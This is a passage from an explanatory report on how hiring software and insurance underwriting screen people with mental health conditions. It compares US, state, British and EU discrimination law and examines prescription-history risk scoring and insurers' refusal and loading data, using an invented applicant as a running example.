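An applicant may need an accommodation for the hiring test as well as in the job, as in the PTSD example. Under the EEOC's guidance, she can request one by telling the employer that a medical condition may make the test difficult or lower her result, without mentioning the ADA or using the word "accommodation". If she tells the testing company instead, the employer is likely still responsible. The employer must respond promptly. It can ask for medical documents when the need isn't obvious, but it has to keep them confidential and separate from her personnel file.

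An applicant who realises only after a test that her condition affected her performance can ask to be reassessed in another format. The EEOC encourages employers to train staff to recognise such requests. Employers never have to lower their production standards or remove an essential part of the job.

The EEOC recommended that employers tell applicants in advance which traits a tool measures, how it measures them and which disabilities might lower the score, because applicants who don't know what a test measures can't tell whether to ask for an accommodation. This was good advice, but the ADA doesn't explicitly require it, and the EEOC has since taken down the document.

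### What the federal government has withdrawn

The EEOC and the Justice Department published companion guidance on hiring software in May 2022. Cullen (2025), in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*, reported that the EEOC removed AI documents from its website on 27 January 2025, after President Trump ordered a review of the previous administration's AI policies. The EEOC's ADA guidance was among them, according to the law firm Seyfarth's annual review, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The NAACP Legal Defense Fund hosts a copy. In July 2026, the Justice Department's shorter guidance was still on ada.gov and referred readers to the EEOC document for more detail.

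Neither document had the force of law. Both explained duties that the ADA already imposed, so removing one did not change employers' obligations. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a note on the missing pages from the law firm Cooley, makes the same point. But applicants and employers did lose the clearest official examples.

Three later federal actions concern disparate impact. Reports about them often don't make clear whether they affect disability claims.

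| Federal action | Does it reach disability claims? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC guidance on hiring software, May 2022 | Yes, the EEOC wrote it for the ADA | Off the EEOC's website since January 2025 |
| Justice Department guidance, May 2022 | Yes, also on the ADA | Still on ada.gov in July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14281, April 2025 | Its wording is broad enough, but it affects only enforcement | Agencies follow it; the ADA is unchanged |
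| Justice Department opinion, 9 June 2026 | No, it covers Title VII only | Guides federal agencies; courts need not follow it |
| Planned rescission of the Uniform Guidelines | No, the guidelines never covered disability | Under White House review since October; no final rule seems to have followed |

The executive order goes furthest, with the stated aim of ending the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). A president can tell agencies which cases to pursue, but only Congress can amend the ADA. The order led the EEOC and the Justice Department to drop the theory in their own civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, has said the agency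 will "fully and robustly comply".

It is unclear how the EEOC will treat screen-out claims. One agency lawyer could argue that a claim about one applicant's lost job isn't a disparate-impact claim, because it needs no comparison between groups. Another could answer that it still concerns the unintended effects of a neutral rule. In March 2026 the EEOC's website still carried an enforcement plan that listed discrimination by hiring software as a priority (National Law Review, 2026). A newer plan, dated 4 June 2026, puts disparate treatment first, according to National Law Review. An applicant who complains that software treated her employment gap like anyone else's shouldn't count on the agency to take up her case.

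### The Justice Department's opinion and the reply

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, explains the administration's legal reasons in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion the EEOC requested. The office argues that if employers face liability for unequal results, they will start making decisions by race to avoid being sued, and that the Constitution doesn't let the government push them into doing so.

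New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city could use the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them because of the race of those who had passed. It discarded them, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself discrimination.

The office would keep disparate-impact claims as a way to expose hidden intentional discrimination, but with much stricter conditions. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar screens would count as job-related unless they had no plausible connection to the job. Applicants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer and has less disparate impact. The Justice Department said the opinion would let businesses hire based on performance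 without fear of a lawsuit over unequal outcomes.

Former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July 2026 in a statement summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They pointed out that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that doesn't depend on motive. They also objected that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote only for himself. They were worried about AI too, calling disparate-impact law one of the few guardrails that make employers check automated screens and warning that the opinion would encourage the use of untested ones.

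The former officials are more persuasive on the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and put the burden of proving business necessity on the employer, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption that tests are job-related. The constitutional question is more open because the Supreme Court expressly left it undecided in *Ricci*. Private applicants and state agencies can still sue under current law.

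The opinion never mentions the ADA, and its reasoning applies poorly to disability. In a footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel sets age discrimination aside because courts don't treat age as a suspect class, a category like race that triggers the strictest constitutional review. Courts don't treat disability as a suspect class either. The central concern, that employers will take a protected characteristic into account, is also much weaker under the ADA, which requires them to do so whenever a disabled person needs an accommodation.

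The opinion could still affect Ruth because Title VII and the ADA both use the phrase "job-related" and "consistent with business necessity". The Office of Legal Counsel reads it to mean no more than reasonable or helpful, and an employer defending against a screen-out claim could ask a court to read the ADA the same way. The applicant would answer that the ADA, unlike Title VII, also requires that no reasonable accommodation would have solved the problem.

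### Why the Uniform Guidelines matter less for disability

The EEOC's planned rescission of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, would have no direct effect on disability claims. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that the rescission would not bind other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management has already removed references to the guidelines from its own rules.

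The guidelines also describe how to validate a test, and courts have long accepted that method as a way to prove business necessity. Without the guidelines, employers and applicants may have less common ground when they argue about whether a questionnaire measures anything the job needs. Courts may keep using the method anyway, because it reflects decades of professional practice.

### State and city rules

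As federal agencies step back, state law matters more, and some of it covers mental health conditions explicitly.

Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems since 1 October 2025. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, and prohibit discriminatory selection criteria, including proxies. They note that tools measuring reaction time or analysing facial expressions or tone of voice may disadvantage people with certain disabilities. A game or puzzle likely to elicit information about a disability can count as a medical inquiry. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias and how they responded to the results. California's definition of disability is also wider than the ADA's, because a condition only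 has to limit a major life activity, not "substantially" limit it.

Illinois House Bill 3773, which took effect on 1 January 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act. It prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whether or not they intend to. Protected groups include people with mental disabilities. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The only proxy the law mentions is ZIP codes, so an applicant who objects to being penalized for an employment gap has to rely on the general ban on discriminatory effects.

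In 2024 Colorado passed the most ambitious state AI law, which would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems. Lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law mainly requires employers to tell people about the technology, explain adverse decisions, and let people correct their data and ask for a human review. Colorado's ordinary ban on disability discrimination in employment still applies. A federal executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's original law in particular.

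New York City's Local Law 144 has the narrowest scope on disability exclusion because its annual audits leave out disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant with depression could pass. Employers must give candidates ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting an accommodation or another selection process, but a request alone doesn't oblige them to provide another process. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17.

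An employer that hires across the country can't apply four versions of the law to one online application. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* suggests that in practice, such an employer often has to follow the strictest rule that applies to any of its applicants.

### Great Britain

The Equality Act 2010 divides the subject differently. Four of its sections matter most to a hiring screen.

Section 60 restricts health questions before a job offer. Employers may ask in order to arrange adjustments to the assessment, to monitor diversity, or to check that an applicant can do a function intrinsic to the job. An applicant can't sue over the question alone, because only the Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce section 60 directly. But if the employer asks and then rejects her, a tribunal can presume discrimination unless the employer proves otherwise. There seems to be no clear ruling on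 whether a personality test item about mood counts as a health question.

Section 15 prohibits discrimination arising from disability, which means treating someone unfavourably because of something that results from their disability, unless the treatment is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Ruth's case fits this closely, since her ten-month gap results from her depression and the scoring rule penalises the gap. She wouldn't need statistics or a comparison with anyone else. The employer has a defence if it didn't know of the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. If Ruth doesn't disclose her depression, the gap on her CV is unlikely to be enough to defeat that defence.

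Section 19, on indirect discrimination, has no such defence, so an employer can be liable for a neutral rule even if it knew nothing about the applicant's health. But the applicant must show that the rule puts both her and people who share her disability at a particular disadvantage. Unlike American law, British law therefore makes an applicant choose between disclosing her condition, which lets her argue from her own case, and relying on evidence about the group.

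Section 20 requires reasonable adjustments, and again the employer must know, or be reasonably expected to know, about the disability and the disadvantage.

*Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017) shows how these sections apply to an online test. Terri Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, applied for a job as a trainee government lawyer. The first stage was a multiple-choice test of judgement, and she asked to give short written answers instead. The recruiters refused but offered extra time at a later stage, and she narrowly failed the test. The tribunal found indirect discrimination, discrimination arising from disability and a failure to make adjustments, and the appeal tribunal agreed. Her compensation was only £860. The test had a legitimate aim, but the recruiters could have assessed the same skill through written answers. Brookes had an autistic condition rather than a mental health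 one, and she had told the recruiters what she needed, but an applicant whose depression makes a test format unsuitable could use the same argument.

### The European Union

Directive 2000/78, which EU countries have written into their national laws, bans direct and indirect discrimination in employment on grounds including disability. It also requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation unless the burden on them would be disproportionate. It doesn't cover private insurance.

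In *HK Danmark* (2013), the EU's highest court considered a Danish law that let employers dismiss staff on shorter notice if they had taken 120 days of paid sick leave within a year. The court reasoned that such a rule can indirectly discriminate against disabled workers, because they face an extra risk of illness, and left the Danish courts to decide whether it was justified. The same reasoning should apply to hiring software that deducts points for time out of work, if disabled people are more likely to have been out of work.

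The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the companies that build and use these systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, document how the systems work and design them so people can oversee them. Employers must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell candidates about its use. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

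In exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, suppliers may process health data when they need it to detect and correct bias. That would allow the kind of test that American suppliers say they can't do. Life and health insurers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, a duty that most private employers don't have.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for both hiring and insurance on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on in May 2026, moves the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their suppliers change the design significantly, so an employer could keep using an old tool for years.

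Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the workplace includes recruitment, and detecting depression or burnout among staff doesn't qualify for the medical exception. A video interview that labelled each of a candidate's answers "happy" or "angry" from her face, like the practice test in the American study by Luria and colleagues, would be illegal in the EU.

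The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. It does not cover software that analyzes a transcript and marks the candidate down for gloomy wording, although the result may be the same for someone with depression.

### Ruth's application under American law

Software scored Ruth's customer-service application 69 out of 100, below the cut-off of 75. Under the ADA, the first question is whether the employer sought medical information too early. Scoring the dates on a CV isn't a medical examination, but if the next stage had included the MMPI or asked whether she took an antidepressant, she would have a claim even if a court decided that her depression wasn't a disability.

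On the second question, Ruth has a good case. Her depression caused the ten-month gap, and she would have scored 89 without the 20 points deducted for it. Her claim doesn't depend on how other applicants with depression did. She feels well now and might pass the personality questionnaire. If it doesn't hurt her result, she can't bring a screen-out claim over it, even if it puts people who are currently ill at a serious disadvantage.

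The employer then has to justify the deduction. Applying it to every applicant with a gap, whatever the cause, is no defence to a screen-out claim. The employer might also argue that recent practice matters in customer service, but it would need evidence, and the rule looks arbitrary because the deduction for ten months away outweighs the points for three years of experience. If a court accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of business necessity, a plausible connection might be enough. On the ordinary reading, the employer would have to show that the gap helps predict how Ruth would handle customers, and a short work sample would be a better predictor.

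In theory, the employer could easily have accommodated Ruth by ignoring the months she spent in treatment, and ignoring three of the ten would have brought her to 75. But she didn't ask, because she didn't know about the deduction and asking would have meant revealing her depression before she had a job offer. The employer will say that it can't accommodate a condition it didn't know about. She can reply that the deduction was unlawful even though she made no request, because it wasn't necessary for the job.

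She will have difficulty proving any of it because the 69, the cut-off and the 20 points are all in the employer's system, and the email she received said only that other candidates were a closer match.

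## How insurers screen applicants for mental health conditions

A life insurance application form can include several pages of health questions. Insurers typically ask about diagnoses, medication, hospital stays, time off work, self-harm and suicide attempts, but their questions vary. D'Arcy (2023), in *The challenges people with mental health problems face with different insurance products*, quotes an applicant who found that one insurer treated suicidal thoughts like suicide attempts while another asked only about attempts.

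Ruth answers that she had one episode of depression, was out of work for ten months, never went to hospital and still takes an antidepressant. Software then applies the insurer's rules to her answers. To give two invented examples, one rule might accept anyone whose only episode was mild and ended more than five years ago, and another might send anyone with a recent suicide attempt to a specialist. In the United States, the insurer will usually also check her answers against outside records.

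### The records an insurer checks

Many American life insurers offer accelerated underwriting, which replaces the medical exam and blood test with database searches and can produce an answer in days. Salangsang (2026), in *Declined by a machine?*, an article for insurance agents, lists the main sources. The insurer buys several years of the applicant's pharmacy records. It also checks MIB, the industry's shared record of earlier applications, where it can find out about depression that the applicant disclosed to another insurer three years ago. Many insurers add credit-based scores and driving records. The software then approves the application, refuses it, raises the price, or refers it to a human underwriter without telling the applicant.

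Insurers can also buy medical claims data, the billing records that doctors and therapists send to health insurers. *Underwriting Mental Health Risk*, a presentation on disability cover by May, Tracey and Sholtis, describes a 42-year-old lawyer who had listed vitamins and no illnesses on an earlier life insurance form. His claims data showed 33 hour-long therapy sessions in ten months and a repeated diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder. He had no related prescriptions, so a pharmacy search alone would have missed the diagnosis.

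### How insurers infer an illness from a drug

RGA, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), did an early study of pharmacy records using data from Milliman, which sells prescription histories and risk scores to insurers. The study covered 1.1 million people who applied for insurance between 2005 and 2007. Milliman had labelled each drug green, yellow or red, depending on whether it suggested a low, moderate or high risk of death. RGA's underwriters and doctors then adjusted the list, mainly to reduce the number of red drugs. A drug's colour depended only on its generic name, not on the dose or the reason for the prescription.

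RGA matched the applicants to death records and compared deaths in each group with the number expected for people of the same age and sex. Applicants with at least one red drug had a relative mortality of 163.5%, where 100% is the average for all applicants. This was nearly double the 85.1% for applicants whose records showed no red drug.

RGA estimated that an insurer saved about $4,200 on a $250,000 policy by identifying an applicant with a red drug, and that a search cost around $12. Only 11.7% of the records contained a red drug, so the insurer spent about $100 on searches for each one it found. It therefore recovered the cost of its searches if one red result in 41 revealed something it wouldn't otherwise have learned. This gives insurers good reason to search everyone, including applicants like Ruth who have answered every question. RGA also expected the searches to discourage people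 from lying on the form.

Applicants who took only green or yellow drugs had lower mortality than those who appeared in the search but had collected no prescriptions. RGA suggested that people with prescriptions may see a doctor more regularly, and that some people without any may be ill and not know it. This looks encouraging for Ruth, but the study gave no separate result for antidepressants. Most of the data came from the first two years after people applied for health or long-term care insurance. RGA also didn't know who smoked, and thought smoking probably explained some of the extra deaths among people taking red drugs.

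Life insurers have widely adopted some form of prescription scoring, according to *Low-Severity Prescription Medication Histories* (Cusumano, Johnson and colleagues, 2021). RGA's product scored each drug from 1 to 10, and the highest-scoring drug set the applicant's overall score. The published examples of low-scoring drugs include treatments for acne, allergies and high cholesterol, but no psychiatric drugs.

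The full lists don't seem to be public, so Ruth can't look up the colour or score of her antidepressant. The best public guide is a set of slides by Coller (2016), a Milliman pharmacist, in *Underwriting with Prescription Histories Across the Mental Health Continuum*. The slides describe a more detailed method than colour codes, with rules that can also depend on dose, drug combinations, how often the patient collects prescriptions and the doctor's speciality.

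| What the pharmacy record shows | What an underwriter might infer |
|---|---|
| One common antidepressant | Depression at an early stage |
| Several antidepressants, one after another | A patient trying drugs until one works |
| An antidepressant together with a sedative, an antipsychotic or a second antidepressant | More advanced depression, possibly resistant to treatment |
| Lithium, or certain epilepsy drugs, with or without an antipsychotic | Bipolar disorder |
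| Antipsychotics, sometimes with other drugs | Schizophrenia |

Ruth's single antidepressant puts her in the first row. But many psychiatric drugs have several uses, and Coller acknowledges that it is hard to infer a condition from a drug. His slides list the antipsychotic Seroquel as a treatment for insomnia and the antidepressant bupropion as an aid to quitting smoking. Salangsang warns that an insurer may take an antidepressant prescribed for migraine as a sign of a mood disorder.

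Suppose 1,000 applicants take the same antipsychotic, 300 for schizophrenia and 700 to help them sleep. The 300 die at three times the usual rate and the 700 at the usual rate, so the group as a whole dies at 1.6 times the usual rate. A colour code based on the drug's name would match that average, but it would understate the risk for everyone with schizophrenia and overstate it for everyone else.

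### What current models use

Milliman's newer products replace the three colours with a score that combines many features of an applicant's record to estimate her risk of death relative to people of the same age and sex. *Milliman Risk Score 2.0*, an assessment by the reinsurer Munich Re, describes an additional flag, which each insurer can customise, for people taking medication for a condition with high mortality. Two insurers using the same score could therefore treat the same antidepressant differently.

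The latest version, Risk Score 4.0, can combine prescriptions, medical claims and credit data. Wong-Stewart, Hu and Ma (2026), in *RGA Validation*, tested it on 57.6 million people who applied between 2005 and 2024, 3.1 million of whom had died. The score separated high-risk from low-risk applicants better than the previous version. But some or all of the test data may have been used to build the model, which would make the score look more accurate than it is.

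Many insurers set a cut-off for these scores and refuse applicants above it, or send them to full underwriting with a medical exam and doctors' records. The colours are also still used. When Wong-Stewart and colleagues defined a group of standard-risk customers for an example, they left out anyone with a red drug.

In the new data, people with no prescription record had lower mortality than those with one, the reverse of the 2005–2007 study. Wong-Stewart and colleagues suggest that the change may reflect how Milliman compiled the records. The comparison also differs because the group with a record now includes people taking red drugs. A model may not rate Ruth as lower risk for being in treatment.

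Credit data could count against her too. Adding it helped most with applicants aged 18 to 35. Among the 30% of them with the best scores, relative mortality fell from 31% to 26%. But debt can be a proxy for a mental health condition. *Written off?* (Lees, 2023), a report for the British research charity Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, cites the charity's earlier finding that problem debt is three and a half times as common among people with mental health problems. If the same is true in the United States, someone who borrowed money while she was ill could still have a worse score after she recovered.

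Munich Re's *Milliman Irix®*, which covers version 3.0, describes tests for bias by age and gender but none by disability. As with hiring software, passing such tests does not show a lack of bias against people with depression.

It is difficult to say how far software has taken over this screening. *AI and Life Underwriting in Transition* (Poon-Affat, 2026) reports an expert panel's view that AI already has value in life underwriting, but that how much depends on the insurer's data and staff. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the industry, found AI-driven underwriting among recent innovations in the market for life and similar cover (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes interim report on market study*, 2026).

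### When a person takes over

The rules refer Ruth's application to an underwriter, who asks her doctor for a report. The underwriter looks at how severe the depression is, when it was diagnosed, any self-harm or hospital stays, other illnesses, and how well treatment is working. A score on a clinical questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 can help, but underwriters don't usually convert it directly into a price.

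The timing of an application matters. May and colleagues describe an ear, nose and throat surgeon who first saw a psychiatrist in March 2021 about stress at work and began taking an antidepressant. One insurer refused him disability cover in April because of anxiety. According to his later records, he had missed no work and was doing well on the drug. When he applied again, he left the treatment off his medical history, and a search of pharmacy records revealed it.

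Insurers may refuse some applicants before anyone reads their doctor's notes. In *Double jeopardy* (Journal Gazette, 2026), Indiana writer Jama Ross describes applying to increase her life cover. Her laboratory results were excellent, but the insurer refused her over "treatment for anxiety" and a "diagnosis of PTSD". By her account, she saw a counsellor once a month, occasionally took a blood-pressure drug for night terrors, and had no history of self-harm. A list of drug names would probably have linked that drug to high blood pressure, so the insurer must have learned of the PTSD another way, such as from medical records or her own answers. The insurer's account isn't public.

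The Society of Actuaries, the professional body for American actuaries, concluded from its research on mental health and mortality that if an applicant's diagnosis comes with a clear treatment history, an insurer may offer a different policy, such as cover for a fixed term instead of for life, when it would otherwise have refused.

### Loadings, and why they can outlast the illness

Insurers' standard prices already allow for mild mental health conditions because many of their customers have had one. Ruth might therefore get standard terms. If the underwriter thinks her risk is higher than the standard price allows for, the insurer will usually charge her a higher premium, called a loading. Insurers are more likely to exclude the condition, or to postpone or refuse cover, when they think the extra risk is too large to price affordably or when they can't estimate it.

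Insurers usually set loadings in steps of 25% of the standard risk premium, which is the part of the price that covers expected claims. American insurers often call these steps "tables". Salangsang gives the example of a 44-year-old who runs half marathons and receives a "Table 2" rating, usually a 50% loading, with no explanation.

Ruth's underwriter also decides on a 50% loading, which implies that she is about one and a half times as likely to die during the policy as a standard customer. If $16 of the standard $20 monthly premium covers expected claims, the loading adds $8 a month, or $2,400 over 25 years. A 25% loading would have cost her half as much.

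The loading normally stays for the whole policy, even if Ruth stops taking the antidepressant and never becomes depressed again. Underwriters assess her once, when she applies. The research they rely on often follows people for many years and reports a single average death rate, which doesn't show whether most of the extra deaths came soon after the illness. (The next section looks at how the risk changes over time.)

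She could cancel the policy and apply again once she has been well for longer, but she would be older. If the standard price for a new customer had risen to $26 by then, she would save only $2 a month, and any new illness could leave her worse off. Many people also can't choose when to apply, because they need the cover when they buy a home or have a child.

Insurers could use loadings that end after a set period for mental health conditions, as they already do for some physical ones. They could also let customers ask for a review after a few years that could lower the price but not raise it. Gen Re, a reinsurer, has designed a prototype with regular reviews, the first after 12 months for milder conditions and after three years or more for severe ones. If reviews can raise the price, some customers might avoid seeking help, but if they can only lower it, the insurer may have to charge everyone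 slightly more at the start.

### Why disability cover is harder to get

Life insurance pays when the customer dies. Income protection, called disability income insurance in the United States, pays a monthly sum while she is too ill to work. Total and permanent disability (TPD) cover, common in Australia, pays a lump sum if she is unlikely ever to work again. An episode like Ruth's would cost a life insurer nothing, but an income protection insurer might have to pay for most of the ten months. *Under Pressure* (Back and Whyte, 2025) reports that mental health is now the leading cause of TPD claims in Australia, and Insurance Business' *Australian life insurers challenged on mental health disclosure practices* reports that it accounts for nearly a third of those paid.

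A mental health exclusion reduces cover much more in a total and permanent disability (TPD) policy than in a life policy. In a life policy, it mainly affects deaths by suicide, which many policies already exclude for the first year or two. In a TPD policy, it removes cover for the most common reason for a claim.

American disability insurers often limit mental health claims for every customer, including those who have never been ill. May and colleagues compared the contracts of eight insurers. In most, the standard policy stops paying for a mental health claim after 24 months or can include that limit. Two insurers give full cover and offer the limit as an option. The 24 months are usually a lifetime total across all mental health claims. One insurer charges about 15% of the total premium to remove the limit, and another gives a 10% discount to customers who accept it.

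### How often applicants are refused, loaded or excluded

Few figures on outcomes exist, and the most detailed come from Australia, where advisers at Skye Wealth analysed about 300 anonymised policies for clients with mental health conditions. *Mental health conditions a significant barrier to insurance* (Arkinstall, 2024) reports the combined results for life, TPD and income protection cover.

| Applicant's history | Standard terms | Exclusion | Loading | Refusal |
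|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 38% | 28% | 6% | 17% |
| Anxiety | 36% | 26% | 7% | 19% |
| Self-harm | 22% | 14% | 8% | 42% |
| ADHD | 33% | 20% | Not reported | 30% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, and Arkinstall doesn't explain the remainder. The combined figures also don't show the large differences between products. For income protection, insurers refused 38% of applicants with depression, 44% with anxiety, 42% with PTSD and 73% with ADHD. They also refused a third of those who had reported grief. For TPD cover, exclusions were the usual outcome, and 54% of applicants with depression received one. Loadings were most common for life cover, where 41% of applicants with PTSD had to pay more.

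All of these applicants came through one firm of specialist advisers, which could bias the figures in either direction. People who expect difficulty getting cover may be more likely to use a specialist, but a specialist also knows which insurers to approach. The numbers are also small, so the percentages are imprecise. If 50 of the policies involved depression (Arkinstall gives no count), the true share on standard terms could be anywhere from about 25% to 50%, allowing for chance alone. The gap between income protection and the other products is more believable than any single percentage, because it fits the reason insurers are cautious.

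The Life Code Compliance Committee, which monitors the Australian life insurance industry's code of practice, reviewed 48 underwriting guidelines. Only two included a higher premium or a cap on cover as an alternative to excluding or refusing someone, according to Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Life insurers continue to exclude and deny consumers*. The committee found that what people disclosed had "little to no influence on the final decision", even when their condition was mild or well managed. This fits the low share of loadings in the Skye Wealth sample, but fits less well with the 38% of applicants with depression who got standard terms. Practice may be less rigid than the guidelines, or the advisers may have chosen insurers well.

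The committee also found that insurers lacked reliable data on what happens to people who disclose a mental health condition, and Life CCC (2025) asked them to collect it. Until they do, nobody can know how often insurers across the industry refuse applicants like Ruth.

### Travel insurance in Britain

Researchers can test travel insurers' screening directly, because websites give a quote within minutes. Lees and colleagues at the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute requested quotes from 15 British insurers for invented customers who differed only in their health. The "stable" customers were managing their condition with treatment. The "more severe" ones had been admitted to hospital voluntarily more than once in the past two years and had a compulsory admission in the past five years.

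| Invented customer | Average quote | Refusals | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical condition | £13.71 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Stable depression | £14.24 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| More severe depression | About £47 | 0 of 15 | 2 |
| Stable bipolar disorder | About £49 | 0 of 15 | 1 |
| More severe bipolar disorder | About £148 | 9 of 15 | 2 |

One customer with stable depression would have paid about 50p more to insure a trip, while one with stable bipolar disorder would have paid more than three times the standard price. For the most severe case, the six insurers that offered cover quoted between 6 and 27 times the standard price. Exclusions didn't necessarily lower the price, so some customers would have paid full price or more for less cover.

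All five exclusions came from large insurers. The specialists in existing medical conditions refused only one customer, while large insurers refused three and small ones refused five. The specialists' prices were not much different from the others'. Most of the 15 insurers wouldn't cover anyone who was waiting for a diagnosis, which could affect people on a long waiting list.

These results are nearly four years old, but prices for some people remain very high. Money and Mental Health (2025) highlighted research by the consumer group Which? that found one insurer raised its price by 1,159% for a traveller with bipolar disorder and personality disorder. In August 2026, Money and Mental Health (2026) reported that it and the Association of British Insurers were jointly leading a working group on the problem.

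No comparable test of life insurance exists, but people in the charity's research panel described similar refusals for life and income protection cover, including one whose condition had been well managed for years. Another, who was self-employed, offered to accept an income protection policy that excluded mental health but, according to D'Arcy, was told that no cover was possible without first stopping their medication. These accounts show that such refusals happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

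### Applicants who don't disclose

In Lees's survey of the panel, 29% had decided not to tell an insurer about a mental health condition when asked. Most didn't realise that the insurer could later reduce or reject a claim, or cancel the policy. American applicants who do this are more likely to be found out, because insurers there can search pharmacy records.

Nondisclosure also distorts insurers' data, as it does an employer's audit. If people with milder depression are less likely to disclose it, those who do disclose will look riskier than people with depression are on average.

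## Whether the risk data justify exclusions and higher premiums

Ruth's underwriter added 50% to the price of her life cover, and an income protection insurer might have excluded depression or refused her altogether. Insurers defend these decisions by saying that people with a mental health condition cost more to insure. The data support this well enough to justify a modestly higher premium on some life policies, but they give little support for refusing life cover to someone like Ruth. For disability cover, insurers often don't have the data to say how much more she would cost to insure.

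### Why insurers refuse people instead of charging more

In this report's first example of adverse selection, an insurer could discover the difference in risk by asking about health, then adjust the price. Differences that only the applicant knows about are a harder problem. Two people can have the same diagnosis and prescription, but one likes her job and has a patient manager while the other is already thinking of leaving hers, which no medical record would show.

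Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, argues that insurers reject some people instead of quoting them a high price because applicants know things about their own risk that insurers don't. In a hypothetical example, a policy pays $50,000 to anyone who becomes unable to work. The applicants all have the same history of depression, but they fall into five equal groups whose yearly chances of claiming are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each applicant knows her own chance, while the insurer knows only the average. Everyone will pay up to 10% more than her expected claims, so the 1% group will pay at most $550 and the 5% group at most $2,750. The insurer starts by charging $1,500, the average expected cost per applicant.

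| Yearly price | Groups that buy | Average cost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 3%, 4% and 5% | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | 4% and 5% | $2,250 |
| $2,250 | 5% only | $2,500 |

Each price rise drives away the lowest-risk customers who remain. The insurer ends up selling to one applicant in five at $2,500 or more, and may decide not to offer the coverage at all.

Hendren tested the idea on survey data collected from 1993 to 2008 from Americans, mostly over 55. The survey asked people to estimate, for example, the chance that their health would limit their work in the next ten years, and later recorded what happened. Among people whom insurers would have refused, these estimates predicted the outcome even after he accounted for what an insurer could find out. He calculated that a market for them could exist only if they were willing to pay a markup of 66% for disability cover or 42% for life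 cover. Among people whom insurers would accept, the required markup was not statistically different from zero.

This is the strongest argument for refusing people, and it applies mainly to disability cover. Disability insurers refused applicants with depression or bipolar disorder, among other conditions, while the conditions Hendren lists for life insurers are a past stroke and current cancer. Even for disability cover, the 66% is a single estimate for everyone insurers refused, including people with back conditions and severe obesity, so it doesn't measure how much people with depression know that insurers don't.

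### Rising claims in Australia

Insurers also point to rising claims, above all for total and permanent disability (TPD) cover in Australia, where mental health accounts for nearly a third of the claims paid. The Council of Australian Life Insurers' *Mental ill health is straining Australia's safety net* reports that insurers paid A$2.2 billion for mental health claims of all kinds in 2024, nearly double the figure five years earlier. The council's factsheet, *Mental health in life insurance* (2025), attributes 80% of the past decade's increase in the permanent disability claims rate to mental ill health.

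The 2026 figures show no improvement. In May, Magill (2026) repeated the figure of a third on behalf of the regulator of Australian insurers, in *APRA Executive Director Jane Magill's remarks to the 2026 All Actuaries Summit*. TAL, a large life insurer, paid almost A$1.2 billion in mental health claims in the year to March 2026, according to Libatique (2026), in *TAL data confirms mental health as life insurance's defining claims problem*. At its competitor AIA, mental health accounted for 28.8% of group TPD claims lodged in 2025, up from 20.4% in 2020 (Hines, *Mental health now drives one in three TPD claims*).

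These claims are a serious problem for insurers. Hines reports that claims on group lump-sum policies, the kind retirement funds buy for their members, rose from 78% of premiums in 2023 to 91% by June 2025. That left 9% for all other costs, and the industry lost money on these policies.

But rising claims don't by themselves justify an exclusion. Suppose 2,000 of an insurer's 10,000 customers disclosed past depression when they applied. In 2015 the insurer paid 8 mental health claims from those customers and 12 from the other 8,000, so a customer with past depression was about 2.7 times as likely to claim. In 2025 it paid 16 and 24. Claims have doubled, so the insurer has to raise its prices. But customers with past depression are still about 2.7 times as likely to claim as the others, so the increase gives the insurer no more reason to single them out.

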